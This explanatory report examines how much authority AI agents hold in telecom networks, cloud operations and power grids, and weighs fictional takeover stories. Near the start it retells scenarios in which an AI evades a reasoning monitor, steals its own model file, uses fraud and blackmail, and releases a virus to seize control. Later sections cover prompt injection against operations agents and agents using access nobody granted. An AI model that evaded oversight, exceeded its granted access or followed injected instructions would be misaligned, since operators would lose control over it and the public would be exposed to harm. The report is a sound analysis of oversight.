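In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, tell a similar story about an AI that begins with much less authority. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 graphics processors for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable has no direct internet access, and Galvanic's software monitors its reasoning for signs that it wants to escape.

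Overnight, Sable's reasoning changes into a form that the software doesn't recognise. Sable then works on the problems in a way that causes Galvanic to unknowingly build Sable's plans into later copies during the next round of training. Galvanic releases the model to corporate customers, whose networks give the copies the outside access that the original lacked. The copies steal the file that contains the model and obtain 2,000 processors, one percent of the number in the test run, through fraud, blackmail or diverted capacity.

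After that, Sable gets much of its authority from people. It secretly engineers a virus that causes cancers, and humanity turns to the AI for individual cures, eventually devoting every available processor in the world to it. When a tenth of the population has died, the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation, and governments and companies hand Sable the economy. Some military AI laboratories stay out of its reach because their networks have no outside connection.

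Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events from among the plausible ones.

### Can capability replace granted authority?

U3 and Sable both illustrate an argument that would make operators' cautious plans much less reassuring. Every limit on an AI relies on something to enforce it, such as access-control software, a monitor or a person who approves its actions. Software has flaws and people make mistakes, so an AI far better than its overseers at finding flaws and deceiving people could get past the limit. Above that level of ability, what the AI controls depends mostly on what it can do and less on the permissions its operator grants.

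In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, AI agents used access that nobody had granted them, so the first step of this argument is no longer hypothetical. Taking control of a company's data centres without anyone noticing would be a much larger step.

The scenarios also suggest that an AI needs more ability when it starts with less authority. Agent-4 in AI 2027 needs only to appear loyal, because OpenBrain gives it the security job. U3 already writes the code and guards the machines, and it waits until it is a hundred times as fast as an expert. Sable begins with a set of mathematical problems, and it has to invent a way of thinking that no monitor recognises and predict how its own training will change it. If this pattern holds outside fiction, tight limits are worth having even though a capable enough AI could break them, because they raise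 the ability an AI needs to take control and give people more time to notice a failed attempt.

The main weakness of the argument is that its supporters assume the AI will have the ability it needs. Clymer stipulates that U3 goes from ten to a hundred times expert speed within weeks. Halfway through the story, he admits that a "superintelligence of the gaps" is an unsatisfying way to explain how the AI wins.

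Critics make the same complaint about Sable, which becomes more capable the more processors it runs on. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on Astral Codex Ten, calls this a "deus ex machina". He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares added an unjustified assumption that turns a gradual story with many competing AIs into one about a single AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. He prefers stories where people hand over control because it makes economic sense. His point about the added assumption holds even though he helped write AI 2027, which is such a story.

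In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier traces the problem to fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it. She argues that the book relies on this idea but gives it only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on it. Collier disagrees, because if AI improves continuously, even quite fast, people get more than one chance to make it safe.

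Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe what those chances might look like. They founded an AI company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They point out that many levels of power lie between a helpless system and one that can conquer the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down and it could not easily take over. AIs at that level would resist control with mixed success, and people could correct problems as they appeared. On this view, before any AI could do what U3 does, weaker ones would have tried something similar and left evidence.

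AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the team's video version of the story, in which Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies, much as current models do. The team argues that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. This answers Alexander's complaint about an invented technique but not the broader objection, because the Sable in the video still needs enough ability to escape, and nobody has shown when or whether such models will have it.

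Gradual progress would not help much if people ignored the warnings it produced. OpenEye's staff catch early versions of U3 cheating, a whistleblower makes headlines, and a rival AI accuses U3, but the company carries on because its competitors are close. Clymer is more hopeful about real companies, and expects safety measures to be fairly effective if they try hard. One of his examples is to continue for some time to use AI designs whose reasoning people can read, even if other designs perform better. OpenEye gave this up when it let U3 reason in numbers, months before U3 took over the data centres.

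## Telecom networks: the six autonomy levels

In Joshua Clymer's story, OpenEye gives U3 more work as soon as U3 can do it, and nobody has decided in advance where that should stop. Telecom operators, which run phone and internet networks, have had a published scale since 2019 that sets out which tasks people keep at each stage of automation. TM Forum, an association of operators and their suppliers, maintains it. Operators want more automation partly because their networks now raise more alarms each day than control-room staff can usefully read (Telecoms Tech News, 2026).

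Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced the six levels in *Autonomous Networks*, a white paper by TM Forum, Huawei and several operators. The table follows the later version in TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024), which splits running a network into five tasks. "Both" means that people and the system share a task. A domain is a part of the network with its own technology, such as the radio access network, which connects phones through masts and antennas.

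| Level | Senses | Finds causes | Decides | Acts | Handles goals | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People | None; the system only helps people monitor |
| 1, assisted | Both | People | People | Both | People | One repetitive subtask |
| 2, partial | Both | Both | People | System | People | Particular units, under fixed rules |
| 3, conditional | System | Both | Both | System | People | Certain domains |
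| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both | Several domains, in selected scenarios |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System | All services and domains, including partners', in all scenarios |

The largest transfer of authority comes between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the system monitors the network in real time and adjusts parts of it under policies that people have programmed, and people still take part in decisions. At Level 4, the system makes decisions without them, and AI generates some of the operating rules. TM Forum describes this as a shift from systems assisting people to people assisting machines.

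### Intent, and why Level 4 stays in chosen scenarios

An intent is a statement of the result someone wants, without instructions on how to achieve it. An operator might ask for clear calls in a city centre during a festival, using no more electricity than usual, and let the system choose which antennas to adjust. In 3GPP's *Concepts and background*, part of the technical standards for mobile networks, handling an intent includes translating it into detailed operations and reporting whether the network has met the goal.

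People and the system share this task at Level 4. The system can do the translating, but it follows rules that people have defined, according to 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*. TM Forum's definition of intent includes constraints as well as goals, so an intent can also limit the system.

Operators move individual scenarios, rather than whole networks, to Level 4. A scenario is one kind of work in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network. TM Forum advises operators to choose scenarios by cost, staffing, technical feasibility and the effect on cybersecurity. Its blueprint proposes 20 scenarios for 2025 to 2027, mostly using AI agents that each work inside one domain. From 2028 to 2030, several agents would work together on more complex tasks across domains.

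One reason for this restriction is that goals conflict. A system that saves electricity by shutting down radio equipment can work against one that improves connection speeds. TM Forum acknowledges that a Level 4 system may be unable to resolve such conflicts.

Other reasons have little to do with caution. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, 60 percent of survey respondents rated integration across domains as very challenging, largely because of the old systems throughout their networks. These systems keep an AI inside one domain whether or not anyone wants that limit as a safeguard, and the limit will weaken as operators replace them.

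Level 5 would extend automation to every scenario and let the system generate its own intents. In TM Forum's example, it could decide for itself whether customers' experience matters more than carbon emissions. TM Forum expects some operators may stop short of this because they don't want to exclude people completely. Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reported that Google Fiber hoped to reach Level 5 on its backbone, the main trunk of its network, by the end of 2025. The certificates that TM Forum's leaders cited in late 2026 were for Level 4.

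### How a Level 4 system repairs a radio fault

Suppose a mast stops carrying calls. In a conventional control room, related alarms can produce separate repair tickets, and engineers have to work out that they share one cause. In TM Forum's Level 4 design, an AI agent collects the alarms, performance data and logs and groups them into one incident. It identifies the affected services, locates the fault and then produces a repair plan.

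If a remote command can fix the problem, for instance by correcting a setting, the agent sends the command, checks the result and closes the ticket. If a circuit board has failed, the agent gives a technician a diagnosis and instructions for the visit. The agent can change whatever its remote commands can reach on the network equipment in its domain, but people still have to replace hardware.

People also review high-risk commands before the agent carries them out. The protection this gives depends on which commands the operator classes as high-risk. An operator with a very short list would have something close to Level 5 for that one job. TM Forum's target is for the system to handle at least 90 percent of fault types automatically, leaving the rest to people.

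When the agent can't finish a repair, an assistant program called a copilot notifies the staff, and an engineer takes over the ticket with a repair guide. Under 3GPP's framework, a decision that a person has reviewed overrides a conflicting decision by the system at every level, including Level 5. A sudden switch between automatic and manual control can disturb the network, and TM Forum makes a smooth switch a main objective.

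In routine cases, the system will usually act before engineers get involved. Boasman-Patel and colleagues expected a Level 4 network to restore service in seconds, compared with hours at Level 2. There can also be too many changes for engineers to check one by one. T-Mobile's technology chief, John Saw, said the company's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

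A system that acts this fast needs a way to undo its mistakes. In June 2026, NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, and the equipment maker Ericsson received a Level 4 validation from TM Forum for a system that deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals. The system can automatically roll back its own changes, but that can't undo harm done in the meantime, such as a failed emergency call. Telecoms Tech News notes that the claim of working without human intervention covers only the standard flow of operations, and advises readers to ask what counts as non-standard and who is on duty when it happens.

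The closest real case to the broken mast is in Malaysia. TeleSemana's *DNB y Ericsson obtienen de TM Forum una validación de nivel 4* (2026) reported on 17 November that Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), a 5G network operator, and Ericsson had gained Level 4 validation for radio fault management. According to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia*, the validation covers equipment, communications and environmental faults, three of the five categories that TM Forum assesses. DNB says 98 percent of its daily incidents fall into these three categories, but the share that the system repairs without help could be lower. DNB's staff still supervise the system.

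### How many operators have reached Level 4

*The whole telecoms industry can learn from CSPs* (Serberis, November 2024) counted fourteen operators that intended to reach Level 4 in some of their operations by 2025. *A regional guide to autonomous networks progress* (Webb, 2025) reported on a TM Forum survey from spring 2025. Four percent of respondents said their company had reached Level 4, 23 percent aimed for it by 2026 and 85 percent by 2030. Respondents assessed their own companies, and the sample included no Chinese operators. Webb thought that the companies already claiming Level 4 probably meant a single domain or process.

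TM Forum's March 2026 assessment also relied on operators' self-reports, from 125 people at 80 companies. Fierce Network reports that 21 percent put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 percent a year earlier. The spring 2025 answers also add up to 21 percent, so the overall level has hardly moved.

Certificates have multiplied much faster. TM Forum's chief executive, Nik Willetts, said in November 2026 that 20 operators held 53 Level 4 certificates, up from six operators with 15 a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Asian operators had earned 87 percent of the 53. TM Forum validates these results, so they are stronger evidence than a survey answer. But each certificate covers one scenario, so an operator can hold several while most of its network stays at Level 2.

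Other organisations find slower progress. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, reported in March 2026 that more than two thirds of operators were still at Level 2 or below and that most expected to reach Level 4 around 2030. According to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*, a small group had demonstrated Level 4 in 2025, but in proofs of concept. A study by the consulting firm Accenture, which Fierce Network also covered, put 79 percent of operators at Level 0 or 1 and found that only 22 percent expected Level 4 by 2030. Neither article explains whether the researchers or the operators assigned the levels. In IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks*, where operators classified themselves, 6 percent claimed Level 4.

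Scores from TM Forum's evaluation tool better show what operators are handing over. The consulting firm Bain analysed self-assessments by 45 operators, each covering at least one scenario since 2024. TM Forum had validated about 40 of the evaluations. Energy saving averaged 3.9, fault management 2.7 and network change 1.9. Bain puts most operators at Level 1 to 2 across all their work.

The low score for network change is the most relevant to the takeover scenarios, because this work includes upgrading and reconfiguring equipment and so comes closer to administrative control than the other tasks do. Operators also have a strong reason to automate it, since TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during such changes.

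Some people in the industry think even the modest public figures are too high. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026) quotes Kailem Anderson of Blue Planet, which sells automation software to operators, as saying that operators have probably inflated the levels they report publicly. He said one very large North American carrier, which the article does not name, privately admitted to being between Levels 1 and 2. Blue Planet gains if operators believe they have more automation to buy. However, TM Forum has itself found its evaluation tool too subjective and too general, and is working to improve it.

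Anderson's colleague Gabriele Di Piazza objects instead that a company which automates one function has not reached Level 4. TM Forum's wording gives both sides some support, since its definition of Level 4 refers to a complex, cross-domain environment but its table allows selected scenarios. Either way, a certificate for one scenario is evidence of authority over that job only. Telecoms Tech News reported that the research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had stopped having a person review exceptions.

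### The six questions at Level 4 and Level 5

| | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Chosen scenarios in one operator's network | The whole network and, by TM Forum's definition, partners' domains |
| Level of authority | Acts alone within limits; people review high-risk commands | Acts alone and sets its own goals |
| Duration | No time limit in the scale | No time limit in the scale |
| Who can revoke it | The operator, whose engineers can overrule the system and take over | The operator, but with no engineers routinely involved |
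| Control over its own monitoring | The scale does not cover it | The scale does not cover it, and "all scenarios" might include it |
| Origin | Granted, one scenario at a time | Granted, probably after many smaller grants |

Neither level requires a system to have power over its own oversight. The five tasks cover the network but not supervision of the system that runs it. Two operators could both reach Level 5 and give opposite answers to the fifth question. One might keep the system's logs and permissions on separate machines that only engineers can change, while the other might let the system manage those machines too.

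An operator could easily slip into the second arrangement, because Level 5 covers all scenarios and includes changes to the network itself. Engineers often reach equipment through the same network, so a system with unrestricted rights to reconfigure it could cut them off, even by accident. Their right to overrule the system would then be hard to use. Boasman-Patel and colleagues advised operators to decide who has the right to set the policies that govern automated decisions. An operator that wanted to keep control at Level 5 would have to reserve that right for people.

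Operators are already asking how much autonomy they can give today's AI agents if they can't prove that an agent stayed within its boundaries, according to *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026). Di Piazza adds that operators learned to trust older machine-learning systems by checking them over time. Because generative AI can make up facts and compound its own errors, he thinks they have to start building that trust again.

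Level 5 would extend beyond one operator, since TM Forum's definition includes partners' domains, but it would not necessarily give the system administrative control of partners' equipment. In TM Forum's architecture, each domain runs independently and domains pass intents to each other, so a partner's network would probably receive a request for a result and choose how to deliver it. Full control of a network also doesn't include administrative rights over the phones and computers that connect to it. The system could still do enormous damage by cutting them off, especially at an operator the size of China Mobile, which had a billion mobile customers in June 2024.

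Control could also cross company boundaries through suppliers, a route the autonomy scale doesn't measure. Ericsson worked on both the Malaysian and the Australian systems. If a supplier could update its agents in many networks from one place, it would have the kind of reach that CrowdStrike's update channel had in 2024.

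## IT operations agents: what they may change and who approves

Engineers at companies that rent computers from a cloud provider can change almost everything about those computers by command. They can start a server, redirect traffic, open a firewall or delete a database. Cloud commands also cover user accounts and permissions, so an AI agent allowed to issue them is closer to having administrative control than a telecom agent that adjusts antennas.

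Two of the largest cloud providers sell IT operations agents. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, put AWS DevOps Agent on general sale on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. Microsoft offers Azure SRE Agent for its own cloud, Azure. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Both agents investigate faults, propose repairs and can carry them out, but AWS's agent has far more built-in limits than Microsoft's.

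### AWS DevOps Agent

A customer first creates an Agent Space, which determines which AWS accounts the agent can look into and which outside tools it can use. A large company may spread its servers and databases over many accounts, and the agent reads logs, performance measurements, tickets and other operational data from all the connected ones. It does this through roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, rather than through an engineer's login. AWS advises customers to make these roles read-only.

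For the agent's first five months on sale, its built-in tools could make no changes in a customer's systems except to open tickets and support cases. On 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*, the company added "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are available by default, while those that create or modify something are off until enabled.

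Customers turn on agent actions in two steps, which Takayama (2026), an engineer who writes for the Japanese technical blog Classmethod, describes in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. They register a special role for each account, then enable agent actions in the settings. AWS supplies a ready-made set of permissions for that role, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026). It allows every operation in every AWS service except for nine groups of services that deal with identities, accounts, organisation-wide settings and sharing, where it allows only a few lookups. Takayama found this rather broad after months in which AWS had carefully limited what the agent could read.

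The policy alone would give the agent close to administrative control of a customer's cloud. AWS calls it a ceiling, and the agent never has all of these permissions at once. An operator must approve each change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and the resources it concerns. Operators can approve only operations on AWS's list of supported actions, even if the role permits others.

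AWS also blocks some operations regardless of what the role allows or who approves them. The agent may not delete servers, databases or other resources; AWS leaves that to people using their own credentials. It may not change permissions boundaries, which limit what a role can do, because they limit the agent too. It also may not pass a role to another service. An agent that could start a new server with a more powerful role might use that server to do things it isn't allowed to do directly.

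Some of these limits are stronger than others. Amazon's access-control system enforces the limits of the temporary credentials on every command, whatever the model does. AWS describes the bans on deletion and role-passing as guardrails that the agent enforces on its own operations. This makes it harder to tell how much they depend on the agent working as intended.

A customer can withdraw the authority by switching agent actions off, removing the special role from an account or deleting the Agent Space. AWS has provided instructions since May for deleting a space and removing the roles created with the service. The temporary credentials expire automatically, but the role and the setting don't, so if a company forgets about them, the agent can still be granted the same maximum permissions.

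### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that its account has permission to run. Microsoft's examples include restarting an application, resizing a server and creating a role assignment, which gives a user or a program new permissions. The agent's account is a managed identity, meaning it belongs to a piece of software, and its permissions are the only limit Microsoft names on what the agent can do.

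The agent's run mode determines whether it needs approval to make changes. It never needs approval to read. In Review mode, the agent proposes each change and waits for a person to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it makes changes without waiting for approval. Customers can also choose a read-only mode for agents that only monitor. Microsoft recommends starting with Review and moving to Autonomous "when you're confident in the pattern".

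Microsoft notes that run modes and permissions work independently. An agent in Autonomous mode cannot repair anything if its identity has read-only access, and an agent in Review mode must wait for approval even if it has broad permissions. Customers can therefore limit the agent in two ways, and a mistake in one matters less if the other is strict. If both are permissive, there is no further limit of the kind AWS applies.

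Azure also lets the agent borrow a person's permissions. If the agent needs to restart a service but its own identity has read-only access, it asks an administrator to authorise the action. It uses that person's permissions for the one operation and, according to Microsoft, then returns to its own identity. The administrator sees a "Grant permissions" button instead of the usual "Approve action", and the result shows who granted the permissions. Only people with the agent's administrator role can grant them, and the action still fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights.

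This applies least privilege fairly well, since the agent's standing authority can stay close to zero. But the size of the temporary grant depends on who approves the request. Administrators often have very broad rights, and they will receive many of these requests during an outage, when refusing keeps the service down longer.

Customers can also connect the agent to their AWS and Google Cloud accounts. Microsoft says the other provider's access system still determines what the agent can reach there. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and choosing write access in Azure doesn't add permissions on Google's side.

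### One incident from fault to repair

Takayama tested the AWS agent on two faults from a demonstration that AWS publishes. In the first, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application connect to its database. The agent investigated the connection failures and produced a repair plan that included adding a firewall rule. When he asked the agent to carry out the plan, AWS blocked it because the operation was not on Amazon's list of supported actions, even though the role's permissions covered it.

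The second fault cut off connections through a NAT gateway, a device that lets servers on a private network reach the internet. This time the agent completed the whole sequence:

1. It investigated the fault and wrote a plan to add the missing network route.
2. Takayama told it in the chat to carry out the plan.
3. The agent paused and requested approval for the operation.
4. He pressed "Approve", and the agent added the route using credentials restricted to that operation.
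5. He checked in the AWS console that the route existed and that the application was working again.

In ordinary use, an alarm can start the investigation automatically. Since July, AWS has run investigation and repair planning as a single flow, so an engineer who opens the incident finds a repair already proposed.

Takayama could judge the plan easily because he had followed the instructions that caused the fault. An engineer woken at night would know only what the monitoring tools and the agent reported. The agent's summary lists its suspected cause and the supporting evidence, which a careful engineer could check. But the engineer is asked to approve only one command, which can be harmless and still be the wrong repair. If engineers mostly stop investigating faults themselves, their approval will show that a change looks reasonable but will be weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right.

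On Azure, the handling of the same repair would depend on the agent's mode and permissions. In Review mode, an engineer would approve it much as Takayama did. In Autonomous mode with sufficient permissions, the agent would add the route and people would learn about it afterwards. With a read-only identity, the agent would ask an administrator to lend it the necessary permissions.

Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* uses a fault that is harder to handle within narrow limits. An online product catalogue starts returning errors because the application's managed identity fails an authorisation check. The natural repair is probably to restore a permission. If a company wants an agent to repair such faults instead of doing it by hand, it has to give the agent some power over who may do what. Companies therefore have an ordinary commercial reason to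 grant the kind of authority that matters most in the takeover scenarios.

### How authority widens without a decision

Even if a customer sets up one of these agents carefully, it can have much more authority a year later. The extra authority comes from several small sources, so nobody has to decide to grant it.

Programs often run with the rights of whoever starts them. Developers often have broad permissions because companies rely on their judgement. AWS warns on its security blog that an agent that inherits those permissions works at machine speed without that judgement. AWS also notes that on one of its hosting services, the role a customer assigns to an agent applies to everything the agent does, and the service's settings can't narrow it for a single task. An agent that needs a powerful permission once a month therefore has it all month, unless its developers build in a way to request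 separate credentials.

Vendors try to save customers the work of setting up a separate identity for every connection. Since 12 August, customers have been able to connect certain outside tools to AWS DevOps Agent without creating a dedicated role. The agent signs its requests with the role it already uses for the account, so widening that role later also widens what the agent can do through the tool. Some services, including GitHub and Slack, need only one registration for a whole AWS account, and each Agent Space then connects to particular parts of the service.

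ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports an April 2026 SANS survey in which 76 percent of organisations had seen sharp growth in accounts that belong to software. The survey covers all software, so it doesn't show how many of these accounts belong to AI agents or what those agents are allowed to do. On 1 December, AWS announced a service that gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity. That would at least let a company see which agent did what and withdraw one agent's access without disturbing the others.

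**Chains of agents.** In June, AWS began letting customers of its DevOps Agent define custom agents for recurring jobs, and letting the main agent pass parts of an investigation to agents that other companies run. Since July, a custom agent that runs out of working memory has automatically handed its task to a sub-agent with the same tools. In September, AWS began letting events in connected products start custom agents, which previously ran only on request or on a schedule.

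Each of these features is useful and fairly modest. Together they allow a message in one company's ticketing system to start an agent that starts another agent, with no person involved until one of the agents requests a change. The person who approves that change may not know the first agent exists. A permission that is safe for the first agent may also be unsafe for the last, which may be reading text that a stranger wrote.

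Many customers attach permission sets that AWS writes and maintains, so they automatically receive any permission AWS adds to those sets. In October, AWS added two permissions to the set for users of DevOps Agent's web application and told customers they did not need to change anything to get them. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) followed the agent's own permissions through successive versions and found that the eighth and ninth added read-only access to new services.

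The ready-made policy for changes can widen less visibly. It allows the agent to change everything except nine excluded groups of services, so it automatically covers any new AWS service outside those groups. The agent is still limited to a list of supported actions, but AWS maintains that list. If AWS adds the firewall operation that Takayama's agent could not perform, agents under the ready-made policy will be able to open firewalls with an operator's approval. Customers can prevent this by writing their own, narrower policy.

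AWS has tightened permissions as well as loosened them. In September, it began requiring anyone who changes an Agent Space's connections to have authorisation for that space. Before then, rights over the connection were enough.

**Routine approval.** An engineer who has approved a hundred sensible restarts will probably look less closely at the next one. If that one is wrong, the approval log will look the same. Microsoft advises moving to Autonomous mode once a pattern has proved reliable. This is more honest than keeping an approval step that nobody takes seriously, because someone at least decides to let the agent act alone and can limit that decision to one kind of incident. But confidence in the agent comes from incidents it has already handled, and serious mistakes are likelier in unusual ones.

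### Why approval has more to protect than before

Approval also helps protect against prompt injection attacks, and Amazon's August change made that harder. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in data that an AI system will later read. Operations agents read a lot of data that could contain such instructions, including logs that may hold text typed by website visitors. In June, AWS listed the agent's inability to change resources first among its safeguards, reasoning that a hidden instruction could not modify anything.

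Customers who enable directed actions give up part of that safeguard. A hidden instruction still can't make a change directly, because a person has to approve it. An attacker would need to mislead the agent into proposing a harmful repair that looks plausible to the engineer reviewing it. The agent also can't alter existing entries in its journal, which records its reasoning and actions. AWS warned in June that tools customers add themselves may lack the protections of its own tools, so a customer who connects a tool that can make changes may create a way around the approval step.

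### Replacing reviewers with rules

Many companies still require a person to review an agent's important decisions. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, reports that many users think this defeats the purpose of automation, since the agents spend their time waiting. Companies have reason to be careful, because agents have leaked customer data and taken important databases offline while trying to finish a task.

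AWS offers a way to resolve this conflict with Greenlight, a service it released as a preview on 1 December 2026. Customers write down what their agents may and may not do, and Greenlight turns this into formal rules. It then uses automated reasoning, which proves statements by mathematical logic, to verify that an agent can't break them. Otherwise, developers would have to test the agent in many situations and could miss important ones.

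A proof of this kind would be a stronger limit than a trained habit or an instruction, but it covers only the rules the customer wrote. An agent barred from issuing a refund above 500 dollars could still issue ten thousand smaller ones if no rule limited the total. Greenlight also takes over some of the work of human reviewers, who can object to an action that no rule mentions. Companies that trust the proofs are likely to let agents do more without asking, which is what AWS built the service for.

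Large customers have not yet gone that far, judging by two that spoke at the same conference. Delta Air Lines helped AWS develop Greenlight, but Delta's agents still work under human supervision, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Delta also built its own kill switch, which blocks traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Cox Automotive paused its wider use of AI until it had built identity controls and guardrails. Companies present their successes at vendor events like this one, so these examples are weak evidence of how other firms behave.

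Delta's switch is a better answer to how fast someone can revoke an agent's authority than any of the two vendors' product settings. However, it depends on the evaluation detecting a problem. An agent that makes 30 changes a minute could make several before the switch takes effect, and the switch would not undo them.

### The six questions for the two agents

| | AWS DevOps Agent, directed actions on | Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous mode |
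|---|---|---|
| Reach | The AWS accounts and tools that one customer connects | Whatever its identity can reach in one customer's Azure, plus any connected AWS and Google Cloud accounts |
| Level of authority | Acts with approval, from a list that AWS maintains | Acts alone within its permissions, and can change the limits if it may assign roles |
| Duration | Temporary credentials for each change; the role and the setting stay until someone removes them | Standing permissions; borrowed ones end with the operation |
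| Who can revoke it | The customer's administrators, by switching actions off or removing the role | The customer's administrators, by changing the run mode or the identity's permissions |
| Control over its own monitoring | Can't alter its journal or permissions boundaries; log settings depend on AWS's list | Depends on the identity's permissions |
| Origin | Granted, with additions that accumulate through updates and connections | Granted, with additions that accumulate through role changes and connections |

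The entry on log settings concerns Amazon's CloudTrail service, which records each approval and action under the name of the operator who approved it, making it the main outside check on the agent. The ready-made policy doesn't exclude CloudTrail, so the ceiling includes changes to it. Amazon's list of supported actions and the need for approval may well prevent such changes. Still, a customer could easily remove CloudTrail from the ceiling and has little reason to leave it there. After the Stryker attack, CISA advised that a second administrator approve changes to administrative roles, and the same rule would be sensible for logging.

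By default, both agents have far less authority than Agent-4 or U3. An Azure agent could come much closer if a customer put it in Autonomous mode and gave its identity the right to manage everything, including role assignments. It could then change most of what the company runs in that cloud and give itself further permissions. The company would have to make several careless choices, but each involves an ordinary setting, and an engineer in a hurry might make them all to get a difficult repair to work.

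Even then, the agent would control only one customer's cloud. The vendors have wider reach, since AWS maintains the list of supported actions for every customer who enables them. A faulty or malicious change to that list could affect many companies at once, as CrowdStrike's file did. Each customer's own role would still limit the damage, and an operator would still have to approve the action. For customers who have replaced that approval with Autonomous mode, the only protection would be the limits they set on the agent's identity.

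## Power grids and armed forces: rules that keep people in command

A mistake by a cloud agent can take down one company's systems, but a similar mistake in a power grid or an army can black out a region or kill people. These sectors also matter most in takeover scenarios, because an AI that controls only computers still needs electricity and can't stop soldiers from cutting the power. Both sectors have rules that predate AI agents, and some are much stronger than others.

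### What a control-room operator decides

Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second, and machines already do much of the balancing without waiting for a person. When a falling tree short-circuits a line, relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second. Control software adjusts the output of power plants every few seconds. In many American markets, another program calculates every five minutes how much each plant should produce.

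Control room operators make the decisions that automatic systems can't. They decide whether to take a line out of service for repairs, how to reroute power if one more failure would cause an overload, and, in the worst case, which districts to black out to save the rest of the grid. They rely on alarms and computer models for these decisions. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room failed without the operators noticing, so they didn't realise that lines were failing. The failures spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

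After that blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the grid enforceable. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and federal regulators approve them. One standard requires grid operators to staff their real-time desks with NERC-certified people, so a company can't leave those desks to software. But the standard doesn't limit how much of the work software may do, so a certified person who accepted every suggestion from an AI would still satisfy it.

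The organisations that run large grids mostly present AI as help for their staff. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations that help staff make faster and better-informed decisions. PJM runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and has run its own AI trials. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI has enormous potential but will take time to fulfil it, and that a company must meet five basic needs to deploy AI and keep it working. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers, spent more than two years on how machine learning could help control rooms handle excessive data and operators' growing mental load. Telecom companies have a similar reason for automating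 their control rooms, so pressure to let AI do more than advise may grow on power grids too.

### Advice, one device and the whole grid

An AI that forecasts tomorrow's demand doesn't affect the grid until someone acts on the forecast. An AI that controls a single battery can work in a closed loop, measuring, deciding, acting and measuring again without a person in between. To control a whole grid, an AI would need much more, including the power to open breakers in hundreds of substations and set the output of plants owned by many companies. None of the grid operators' papers above proposes this.

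The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six allied countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies sort AI uses by how close they are to that equipment. In local controllers, small models trained in advance can balance loads or keep a machine in a known safe state. One step further away, models look for early signs of faults and alert operators. Language models and AI agents mostly belong in business offices, where they work on data exported from the plant.

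The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where an AI rewrites control logic, they recommend safety thresholds or independent sensors that bring a person in when something looks wrong. They advise almost categorically against letting language models make safety decisions, since these models can invent plausible but false information. In one of their examples, an AI that predicts equipment failures has read-only access and recommends maintenance. The worst outcome they list for a similar system is a company replacing a part too early.

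CISA and its partners also prefer setups in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. An AI that took over a utility's business network would then have a copy of the plant's data but could not use that channel to open a breaker.

If an AI fails, the owner should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. That requires staff who still know how to run the equipment, and the agencies warn that people who rely on AI lose this skill. They suggest training operators to check an AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. A utility that skipped this training could keep the formal right to revoke an AI's authority but gradually lose the ability to do so.

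The guidance has no legal force, and the agencies admit that most existing AI standards address office computing. Equipment makers are building AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection. A utility could therefore acquire a closed-loop system through a routine purchase, without deciding to give an AI control. The agencies advise buyers to insist on contracts that disclose built-in AI features and let the operator switch them off.

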